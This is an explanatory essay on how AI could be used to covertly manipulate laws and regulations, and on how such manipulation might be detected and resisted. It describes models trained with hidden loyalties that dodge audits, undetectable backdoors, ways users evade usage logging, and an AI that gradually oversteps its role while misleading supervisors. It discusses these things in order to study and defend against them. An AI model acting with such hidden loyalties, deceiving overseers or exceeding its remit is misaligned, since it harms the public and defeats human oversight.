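| Danger | How it could change a rule | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | An electoral commission's AI carries out an order that its former staff would have refused | The system's instructions and the government's contract with its supplier |
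| Secret loyalty | A drafting tool weakens clauses that would regulate the company that made it | The model, its training data and the code that trained it |
| Exclusive access | A leader's AI finds a legal loophole that nobody else's AI can find | Records of who uses the strongest systems, for what, and with how much computing power |

The dangers can also combine. An executive whose engineers are AI systems that openly obey every instruction could order them to plant a secret loyalty in the next model without any human employee knowing.

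All this is a forecast. Forethought conceded in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work still took many people. It also accepted that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. But it argued that some safeguards, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government, can't change unless both sides agree, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

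### An alignment audit, step by step

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Researchers test auditing methods by planting an objective in a model and checking whether somebody who doesn't know what it is can find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

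Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do the auditing, so that they could run it thousands of times:

1. The researchers chose 14 behaviours to hide. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation.
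2. They trained models to behave in these ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
3. They trained the models not to confess, again by two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. The agent investigated one model at a time without knowing its behaviour. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one extra tool.
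5. The agent finished with ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Some of the tools are black-box, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor can write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, or ask it to write the user's side of the conversation. The second method helped expose a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude. The users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent then posed as staff from different companies and saw the favouritism. The same approach might expose a model that favoured one minister's office.

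White-box tools inspect the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks that activity into features that a person can often recognise as topics. This helped with the model that was biased against AI regulation, a bias close to what the Vermont legislator Monique Priestley feared from AI companies. By chatting with one version of this model, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked more about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. It did better still with two black-box tools that automatically try many prompts, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts with each.

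That version was one of the easier ones to audit. Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. On models trained on demonstrations and then given the stricter training against confessing, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Some tools made things worse. One that pushed models towards honesty led them to admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

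These success rates provide little information about false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had something planted in it and the agent got ten guesses. A legislature that received ten guesses about its drafting tool would have to investigate all ten, and at least nine might be wrong.

### A model loyal to one politician

The experiment closest to the danger Forethought describes is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. With everyone else it behaved like a normal assistant. The training data included many near misses, such as similar conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused.

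The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, giving the auditor more information each time:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what kind of conversation triggers the loyalty | 0% |
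| The politician's name, but not the trigger | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so the differences within the last row may be chance. But the result suggests that an auditor should begin with a list of suspects. For a tool that drafts banking rules, the list might contain its developer, the largest banks and a few senior politicians. Testing every suspect would still take 20,000 conversations if there were 20 suspects, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair. The auditor would also have to run the same tests on an ordinary model, because such models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

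Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random conversations from a training set and rate how concerning each one was. When one in eight conversations came from the poisoned set, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When the share was about one in 32, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned. Even one alarming example is enough to justify a closer look.

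A random sample can easily miss rarer poisoned data. If one training conversation in 1,000 is poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none, so an auditor would have to screen far more of the data. Some attackers may also be able to plant a behaviour through examples that look innocent. Lamerton and Roger cite recent work on such methods and warn that the methods could defeat this kind of check.

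Their model also did something blatant once triggered. If a model made a tax exemption only slightly broader than the drafter asked for, the auditor might find the poisoned example and see nothing wrong with it.

### What auditors need to see

An auditor with nothing but a chat window has little chance against a well-hidden loyalty. Forethought wants AI companies to give auditors:

- the model's internals
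- its training data
- the code that trained the model and the code that generated the data
- the detailed history of changes to that code
- logs of other relevant information.

The code history matters because planting a loyalty in a model may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot in the instructions for a training run than in the finished model. The history would also show who made the change.

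Forethought also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each model, like the fingerprint of a law, as soon as training ends, and storing copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. Checking the model against it would show whether somebody had altered the model between the audit and its use in a ministry, but not whether the model had a loyalty from the start.

Outside auditors have fewer conflicts of interest, but companies may refuse to show them everything. In that case, Forethought proposes that an internal team audit with full access and outsiders audit with less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, announcing that the company will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If it does, the evaluators could check some things that outsiders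 now have to take on trust, but they would still be there at the company's invitation. Companies need outside checks. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), for example, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

Auditors also have to understand what they see inside a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this is becoming more urgent for Anthropic because monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their reasoning unwritten. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. The company already runs monitors that draw on the model's internal activity, but its interpretability team, which studies that activity, judged in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary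 line of defence. A parliament that buys an AI drafting tool shouldn't expect them to be one either.

### Backdoors that an audit can't find

Even a very good audit could miss some hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key work out how to alter a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves it.

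In the simplest version, the altered details contain a digital signature, and the model changes its answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key could find a valid signature by testing applications, even with an enormous amount of computing time.

In another version, the company trains the model properly on the bank's own data but tampers with the random numbers that the training uses. Here the bank can examine the whole model and its training data and still not be able to tell that anything is wrong. What Goldwasser and colleagues proved depends on what the auditor can see:

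| What the auditor can see | Models covered | What the proof assumes nobody can do efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs and outputs | Any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories | Forge digital signatures |
| The whole model and its training data | Random Fourier features, a relatively simple method | Solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
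| The whole model and its training data | Random neural networks with one hidden layer | Find a "planted clique", a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network |

Most experts believe these assumptions, and the security of much online communication depends on the first. But the proofs for an auditor who can see everything don't cover the large language models that draft bills, and the 2022 work left open whether such proofs could extend to models in general. The backdoors switch a classifier's answer when somebody uses a key, whereas a secret loyalty has to influence many different answers without anyone sending a signal. This gives an auditor more chances to notice a secret loyalty.

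The proofs also concern tests of a finished model. An auditor who supplied the random numbers for training, and could verify that the company had used them, would prevent backdoors that rely on tampering with those numbers. A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it by adding a little random noise to each input, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. It is hard to see how this method would apply to the wording of a bill.

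More recently, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that some attackers can't create a backdoor trigger that both works reliably and is impossible to reconstruct. These attackers can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the backdoor. If a model can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender who has full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by repeating the training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with the proof.

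The defender still has to obtain those examples, which is difficult if nobody has yet seen the backdoor operate. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who directly edits the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or tampers with the random numbers used in training. An outsider who slips bad examples into a dataset usually can't do either, but somebody in charge of the training can. This is a good reason to monitor AI companies' senior staff as well as their models, and to give auditors the code history and logs that Forethought asks for.

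### Requests that look ordinary

A person can also misuse a model that has no hidden loyalty, just by asking it for help. Suppose the officials behind the 2006 clause on US attorneys had used a chatbot. In separate requests, they might have asked which posts the Attorney General could fill without the Senate, for a shorter version of the paragraph on vacancies, and for a list of bills sure to pass that spring. A law student could have sent any of these requests, and a model that refused them would be useless for legal work.

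Forethought makes the same point about AI-enabled coups. Some of the preparation looks just like lobbying or other legal activity, and a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. Forethought therefore recommends that AI companies log how people use their systems and review the logs later, alongside information about each user's role and duties. If three people in the same political office each asked a harmless question about vacancies within a month, a reviewer might take a second look, but would probably drop the matter after learning that the office handled routine appointments.

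Users can evade this kind of review by dividing their requests among several accounts or companies, or by running a freely available model on their own computers, which leaves no log with an AI company. The review could also become a means of manipulation, because a government that could read the logs would see the private legal research of opposition parties, campaign groups and journalists, and learn what they were planning.

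The people with the most power over AI may also be able to keep their use of it from being logged. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to their company's systems, on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces legal risk, and that heads of state could cite national security. It proposes that several people monitor the use of the most powerful systems and that security measures bind senior executives too. A chain of fingerprints held outside the company would make it harder to delete the record of an embarrassing session, but only if the session had been logged.

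### Traces that outsiders can follow

Audits and log reviews need the cooperation of AI companies. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the analysis of information, such as company filings or satellite images, that anyone can obtain without secret methods. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether OSINT could help detect AI systems acting outside human control. The study drew on a review of earlier research and interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and human rights investigations.

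The study centres on two threat models. In one, an AI agent escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the other, called "institutional compromise", an organisation gives an AI system legitimate access to its operations, and the system gradually goes beyond what anyone intended. In the study's example, a defence ministry's logistics AI starts making procurement decisions that commanders didn't want, and gives explanations that satisfy its supervisors. After six months, the ministry depends on it too heavily to overrule it easily.

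Institutional compromise is the more relevant of the two for governing rules, and Bollinger and colleagues believe it requires only capabilities AI already has. A ministry that let AI draft its regulations could be compromised in the same way. But the study explicitly excludes people who misuse AI on purpose, so using its methods to look for a manipulative minister goes beyond what it examined.

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces and rate how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would help detection:

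| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of AI being manipulative or ignoring instructions | High | High |
| AI doing far more than a task requires, or using great sophistication for a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI system is really doing | Medium | High |
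| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security and supply chains | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical fingerprints of the infrastructure that agents use | Medium | Medium |
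| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Non-stop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

Bollinger and colleagues describe a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that analysed over 183,000 publicly posted transcripts of conversations with AI and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over that period. People are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, so the share of transcripts with incidents can't be used to estimate how often AI schemes. Officials who use AI to draft confidential regulations are also unlikely to post those conversations.

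Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are rated less valuable, but they are more relevant to governing rules. Governments publish many of them, and journalists can often obtain others through freedom of information requests. They also go back decades, so an investigator can compare a ministry's spending before and after it adopted AI. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for contracts that go to fewer and fewer suppliers, spending that no longer matches the stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually widen a system's role.

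Changes to contracts could be especially informative. Suppose a ministry buys an AI tool to summarise public comments on its proposed rules. Six months later it amends the contract to let the tool draft replies, and a year after that it amends the contract again to let the tool draft the rules. Each amendment is too small to make the news. Anyone who read them in order would see that the supplier now had a role in writing regulations, and could ask whether the supplier had an interest in their content.

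Other public signs can support the records. A ministry might start calling its work "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted", or stop advertising for the staff who are supposed to check the AI's output.

Records like these are most useful for deciding where to send an auditor or which official to question. They would not prove manipulation. A ministry may extend a contract because the tool works well, and spending may go to one supplier because it charges less. Filings can show that a system's role has grown, but Bollinger and colleagues accept that only people inside the institution can tell whether the system's recommendations still match what officials intended.

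The ratings are also untested. Bollinger and colleagues state that they have not validated their methods against real incidents, because nobody has confirmed one. The ratings rest on the judgement of a small team, which did the work in twelve weeks, and of the experts it interviewed. Until there are confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many cases procurement records would have revealed, or how many innocent ministries those records would have put under suspicion.

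### Staff who speak up

An employee who sees a colleague build a secret loyalty into an AI system, or an executive switch off the logging, can report it without any of these methods. Forethought treats whistleblowing as a failsafe when other kinds of transparency fail, and calls for secure reporting channels and protection against retaliation.

In 2026 the law only partly protects AI company staff who report problems at work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January, bars companies that train the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the authorities. The act defines a catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovered that a model was quietly skewing election bills might have trouble showing that this met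 the definition, and a colleague who didn't work on safety might not be protected by the act at all.

Forethought's forecast also suggests that whistleblowers will become scarcer. If AI systems replace most of the engineers at an AI company, or most of the lawyers in a ministry, fewer people will be in a position to notice wrongdoing. Forethought proposes keeping human teams in charge of different stages of AI development, so that no single group controls the whole process. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. Such an alert might catch an open request, but a system secretly loyal to someone could fail to report that person. A request to reword the rules on vacancies probably wouldn't trigger an alert from any system.

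## The case that agreement to resist matters more than detection

A whistleblower's report changes nothing unless somebody acts on it, and some political scientists think getting people to act is harder than detecting manipulation. Many damaging rule changes happen in public and succeed because people disagree about whether they are violations, or because those who object won't accept the consequences of opposing them.

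Redistricting in the United States is an example. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq told Gultasli that American democratic erosion "is proceeding under the cover of law". Huq says the round of redistricting that began in Texas in 2025 has left almost every district safe for one side. The states adopted the new maps openly, so nobody had to leak them.

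Even when changes happen openly, the people who would normally defend democracy often can't agree that the changes are a threat. They know what a violent takeover looks like, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that they find it harder to interpret threats that work through seemingly legal and democratic mechanisms.

### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) describes the protection of rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect the limits on their power only if it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens will react together when an official oversteps them.

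*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tests this model in a laboratory with a ruler and two groups, A and B. If the ruler leaves both groups alone, the ruler gets 6 points and each group gets 8. The ruler can instead take 6 points from A. Half of those points are wasted, the ruler keeps 2, and B gets 1 as a bribe. Each group then decides whether to accept this or resist, without knowing the other's choice. A group that resists loses 1 point, and resistance works only if both groups resist.

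The table shows the points for the ruler, A and B, in that order, after the ruler has taken from A:

| | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| A resists | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

B does better by accepting, whether or not A resists. A expects this, so A accepts too and keeps 2 points instead of the 1 it would have if it resisted alone. The ruler gains 2 points by wronging A, but the three players' total falls from 22 to 19.

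Both groups see exactly what the ruler did, so better monitoring wouldn't help A at all.

The outcome can be different if the ruler takes from both groups at once. Each group then has 2 points if it accepts, 7 if both resist and 1 if it resists alone. A group should resist if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will too. Here the groups have the same interest, and each needs only some confidence that the other will resist.

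Weingast's solution to the first case depends on the groups facing the ruler repeatedly. Suppose that once either group fails to resist a wrong, the ruler takes from both in every later round. If B accepts the bribe, it gets 9 points now and 2 in each later round. If B helps A, it gets 7 now and 8 in each later round. By helping, B gives up 2 points today and gains 6 in every later round, so helping is worthwhile unless B values the next round's points at less than a quarter of today's. A ruler who expects B to reason this way won't try to wrong A.

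Cason and Mui noticed that the ruler can also plan ahead and make B the next victim if B defends A. They tested this with students in the United States and Australia, using neutral wording that didn't mention rulers. Participants playing the ruler did retaliate this way, and they also learned to target one group at a time. In the first ten rounds, rulers who took from both groups met successful joint resistance 69% of the time. After that, over 95% of attempts to take targeted a single group.

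Rulers took points somewhat less often when participants kept the same partners. They took points in 92.5% of rounds when participants met new partners every round, and in 67% to 88% when partnerships lasted, depending on how long the partnership was and whether its end was predictable. Letting A and B privately tell each other whether they intended to resist lowered the rate for lasting partners to between 44% and 60%.

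It mattered a great deal who sent the message. Adding up the results from all the versions with messages gives:

| Who signalled an intention to resist | Cases | Both groups then resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the group that received the bribe | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

A protest from the victim alone had almost no effect. Part of the pattern must come from who sends such messages, since people who say they will defend others are probably more willing to do so anyway. But the pattern suggests that an alarm from the opposition will achieve little unless some of the government's own supporters repeat it.

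In another version, Cason and Mui shuffled the labels so that the ruler couldn't tell who had defended the victim in the previous round. The favoured group then resisted more often. Resistance may be harder outside the laboratory than these figures suggest. Real rulers can often find out who opposed them, and real groups have thousands of members who also have to coordinate with each other.

### Voters who notice and don't mind enough

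The easiest way to resist in a democracy is to vote against a candidate one would otherwise support. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested how many Americans would do this. Participants chose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, policies and other characteristics varied at random. Some candidates also took a position that violated a democratic principle, such as free and fair elections or checks and balances.

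Graham and Svolik found that candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share. The loss fell to 3.5% when they looked only at combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections. Only 13.1% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over a violation if that meant voting for the other party. The share was little higher in primaries, where voters can punish a candidate without helping the other party. The Polarization Research Lab found that 15.9% defected in primaries between candidates with similar policies.

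The vast majority of respondents could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones, so ignorance doesn't explain these results. They cared more about other things, and punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and underpaying taxes than for undemocratic practices.

Graham and Svolik explain this with a formula for how much a voter likes a candidate:

value = −α(*x* − *c*)² − δ*M*

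Here *x* is the policy the voter wants and *c* is the candidate's policy, so the first term grows more negative as the two move apart. *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise. The weights α and δ show how much the voter cares about policy and democracy, respectively.

Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, α is 1 and δ is 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, every voter between 4 and 6 chooses whichever candidate is more democratic. If the candidates move apart to 2 and 8, only voters between about 4.7 and 5.3 still do. Voters value democracy as much as before, but acting on it now means giving up more on policy. This fits the experiment, in which voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished violations at four times the rate of those who strongly favoured one side.

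People may behave differently with real candidates, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the US House. One of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist the day before the vote, after many people had voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with those cast on election day and found that voters punished the assault by switching parties only in politically moderate precincts. This matches the experiment's result, although an assault isn't a rule change.

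These penalties are small, but losing 3.5% of the vote would defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won with 51%. They matter least in safe districts, which redistricting creates, because a party there can lose that many votes and still win easily.

Supporters of both parties also judged violations by the other side more harshly than violations by their own. *The Subversion Dilemma* suggests one reason. In a survey of 1,973 people, the American partisans who most feared that the other party would subvert democracy were also the most willing to subvert it themselves. In two experiments, reducing these often exaggerated fears made people more committed to democratic norms. An alarm from a monitoring system about one party could therefore make the other party's voters more tolerant of violations by their own leaders, and a false alarm might do this without any benefit.

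People also mean different things by democracy. *Democracy I Like* found that Germans and Poles differ mainly in how far they support liberal democracy, and that this explains much of the variation in their responses to undemocratic acts. A voter who thinks the majority should get its way may see a law that weakens the courts as an improvement.

### Reformers who may or may not be autocrats

Even voters who agree on what democracy requires may not know what a government intends. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government that passes a reform that would make later abuses possible. Citizens then decide whether to keep the government before they see how it uses its new powers.

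Monika Nalepa, one of the three, described two kinds of politician in The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says*. One is an ideologue who respects democracy. The other is a "closet autocrat" who appears to respect it at first. Both make large policy changes, but only the autocrat later uses them to gain unchecked power.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a reasonable voter. Suppose she values the government's policies at 10 points more than the opposition's, and would lose 50 points if the government turned out to be autocratic. She should re-elect it if she thinks the chance of autocracy is below 20%. An ideologue and an autocrat would both pass the reform, so its passage doesn't change her estimate. If she puts the chance at 15%, she will re-elect the government, and if her estimate is right, she will help an autocrat about one time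 in seven. If the parties grow further apart and she values the government's policies at 20 points more, she will accept a risk of up to 40%.

So voters can cause backsliding even though they oppose it. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports the model's implications.

The same uncertainty affects emergency powers. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* (Jelnov and Senkov) considers a government that can restrict freedoms in response to a crisis, when nobody else knows whether its motives are good. If the leader is a would-be dictator, only protest by both the opposition and the citizens prevents authoritarian rule. An opposition that objects to everything gives citizens little reason to think a given restriction is dangerous.

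If these models are right, people learn less from finding the reform than from finding its first suspicious use, but by then the government may be hard to remove. One response is to ask for a concession that only an honest reformer would accept easily. For example, the legislature could delay any new powers until after the next election. A government that wants the reform for its own sake loses some time, while a closet autocrat risks handing the powers to an opponent. But the delay could be dangerous in a real emergency.

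### Making it cheaper to object

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose more practical remedies. They expect AI to help lobbyists produce microlegislation on a large scale. Software might detect when a group spends unusual amounts on lobbying around an amendment that benefits it, but they write that "by then, the damage might already be done".

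Sanders and Schneier would start by making bills narrower. Legislators still wouldn't read every page, and Sanders and Schneier don't think they need to. A huge budget bill has to pass, so a legislator who spots a bad clause can't realistically hold up the whole bill to remove it. Senator Leahy's staff objected to the 2006 clause on US attorneys and failed in similar circumstances, since the clause was in a bill to renew counter-terrorism powers. In a separate bill on US attorneys, the clause would have been the main subject of debate.

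They also want more time for public review and testimony between an amendment and the vote. A legislator who is more likely to be exposed has less reason to offer a favour to a narrow interest.

Finally, lobbyists would have to publish, within a few days, a short summary of what they asked legislators for and why they think it serves the public. Current rules are much weaker. North Dakota requires only yearly reports, so a law may pass long before the public learns who lobbied for it. Many states don't count public testimony to a legislature as reportable lobbying.

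A 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data shows what disclosure could add. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but according to Schneier on Security, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. With prompt disclosure, the advocates would have known whose interests they were serving, though they might reasonably have supported the bill anyway.

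All three remedies depend on somebody noticing the clause, but they move detection to before the vote, when objecting is easier. At that stage, a committee can strike out a clause with a single amendment. After the vote, in the US Congress, both chambers have to pass a repeal, and either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto.

The remedies have drawbacks too. Large bills help legislators reach compromises by combining things that different groups want, and a waiting period delays good laws as well as bad ones. A majority determined to hurry can usually waive its own timetable.

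### Can an alarm create agreement?

People who favour detection can reply that a trusted public alarm may itself produce agreement. When the ruler takes from both groups, each will resist if it believes there is more than a one in six chance that the other will. If A and B find out separately, they may both stay quiet because neither knows whether the other has noticed, whereas a public announcement lets each learn that the other knows too.

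Hadfield and Weingast (2014) support this reply in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. They argue that ordinary people can enforce rules by refusing to cooperate with violators or by damaging their reputations, if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. An institution can coordinate them by stating a standard that is stable, open and clear, and that applies to everyone. This gives a monitor a reason to publish its criteria before a violation happens and apply them to all parties.

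This works best when a violation hurts nearly everyone. In the first version of the game, B profits from the wrong done to A, and an announcement doesn't change that. At most, the announcement can persuade B that B might be next.

The alarm also has to be credible. Li, Raiha and Shotts (2022) model a country with an alternative news outlet that can warn voters about autocratic leaders. If voters expect the outlet to "cry wolf", they ignore it, and autocrats win re-election through propaganda. If the outlet is somewhat more reliable, voters listen to it, but competent leaders can start to worry about false accusations, and voters can end up choosing leaders based only on what the outlet reports.

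When fair watchdogs become more cautious, citizens can become less likely to believe them. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer, 2026) describes a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which citizens don't know whether a watchdog is fair or hostile to the government. Suppose 20% of watchdogs are hostile and criticise every questionable act, while the fair ones criticise 40% of them. Then 38% of all criticism comes from hostile watchdogs. If the fair ones become more cautious and criticise only 10%, the hostile share rises to 71%. The fair watchdogs' warnings are now better founded, but citizens have more reason to dismiss any warning as a witch-hunt.

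Gulotty and Luo also find a more hopeful outcome. If citizens reliably remove leaders the watchdog criticises, leaders avoid anything that looks suspicious, and the watchdog's motives hardly matter. Both outcomes tend to sustain themselves, so a country whose citizens have stopped listening can't easily restore trust by improving its watchdogs.

Politicians can make this worse by denying true reports. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* lists more than ten countries where leaders have claimed "fake news", including Brazil, Hungary, Somalia and Turkey. Realistic AI-generated recordings make such denials more plausible.

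### What exposure has achieved

Exposure has sometimes led to a quick reversal. On the night of 31 January 2017, Romania's Social Democratic government adopted an emergency decree that would have decriminalised some abuse of office by officials. The news spread within hours, hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the government withdrew the decree in less than a week. The protesters didn't need the governing party's voters to join them, perhaps because the crowds were so large that people could see how many others objected.

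Two American cases from 2006 fit the coordination model more closely. The clause on US attorneys had taken power from senators of both parties, and Congress repealed it within months of the first press reports. The press reported the flaw in the Deficit Reduction Act within a day, but the Republicans who controlled the House wanted the law and let it stand. Exposure came much faster in the second case but had much less effect.

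Exposing misconduct has had equally mixed results. Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, and reports of bribes in an arms deal with the Swedish company Bofors helped defeat Rajiv Gandhi's Congress party in India in 1989. But Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's 1998 election despite public warnings about his antidemocratic intentions. Critics of the media dismissed the warnings as cover for the opposition. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra remained prime minister after a corruption watchdog accused him of failing to declare assets, which he called an innocent mistake. He also called the case a witch-hunt.

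In Brazil, exposure may have helped stop a change without producing agreement. Right-wing President Jair Bolsonaro pushed for a constitutional amendment to introduce paper ballots, which his supporters thought would make elections more trustworthy. News reports alleged that he wanted grounds to dispute an election he expected to lose. The legislature rejected the amendment, but his supporters weren't persuaded, and less than two years later a crowd of them stormed government buildings in the capital.

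These well-known cases can't show how often exposure works, because they leave out changes that no one ever exposed and minor ones, now mostly forgotten, that an official quietly corrected after a journalist called. A broader comparison of countries that have recovered gives some support to the case for agreement. In the ECPS interview *Even Rigged Elections Can Still Produce Competitive Outcomes*, the political scientist Javier Corrales draws on Poland, Hungary, Brazil and Zambia, among others, to argue that recovery is possible when opposition groups overcome their divisions, bring in new voters and keep believing that elections can be won. Leaders who want to prevent this try to convince people that resistance is futile. In Poland, the government's changes to the courts had been public knowledge for years before it lost power in 2023, so late detection can't explain why the government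 lasted so long.

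## Can a manipulated rule be told from an ordinary one?

People are more likely to act on a warning if someone can explain what is wrong with a rule change beyond its helping whoever made it. Because nearly every rule change helps someone, a monitor needs a standard for separating manipulation from ordinary politics. People who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about that standard.

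The methods described so far mostly leave people to judge for themselves whether a rule was manipulated. Matching a clause to a lobbyist's letter shows where the words came from, and a signed record shows who approved them, but neither shows that anyone acted improperly. Expert-rated democracy scores do include a judgement about what is proper, but critics can reject it.

### A test borrowed from regulatory capture

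Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about a similar problem, how to tell when an industry has "captured" the agency that is supposed to regulate it. The economist George Stigler thought one could infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

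Carpenter and Moss compare this sort of evidence to neighbours' reports that a murder victim argued with his son a few days before the killing. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on that basis.

On their definition, an industry has captured a regulation if its own intent and action have repeatedly directed the regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who claims that this has happened should provide:

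1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that is specific enough for an opponent to show it is wrong
2. evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest
3. evidence that the special interest acted on purpose to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The 2006 clause on US attorneys shows how the test works. On the first part, one could argue that the public is better off when the Senate can reject a president's choice of prosecutor, but a defender of the clause could reply that the old rule let judges choose prosecutors who would later appear before them. The second part is easy to show, because the clause removed a time limit and anyone can compare the old and new texts. The third part is harder, because it rests on a later claim about who asked for the clause.

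Unlike capture, manipulation requires concealment and can consist of a single clause. Concealment is deliberate, so an investigator needs evidence of intent for manipulation just as much as for capture.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their demanding standard will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations of capture are currently more common. They think US airline regulation, before its abolition, comes closest of the American cases to meeting all three conditions, but even there they question the evidence of the industry's intent. Accepting missed cases is less attractive for governing rules, because people who change a rule covertly try not to leave evidence of intent, and a missed change to an election law can be very hard to undo.

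### Intent when AI wrote the draft

The third part of the test is even harder to apply when AI has done the drafting. Suppose a finance ministry wants to spare small lenders some paperwork and asks a chatbot to define "small lender". The draft sets the limit at €30 billion in assets, which also exempts a large bank with €29 billion.

An investigator can deal with the first two parts as usual. The exemption was meant for small banks, and this bank isn't small. It is harder to tell who, if anyone, intended the result. The bank itself may have done nothing. The official may have wanted to help the bank, the company that built the chatbot may have skewed its answers, or the number may have come from an older law in the training data.

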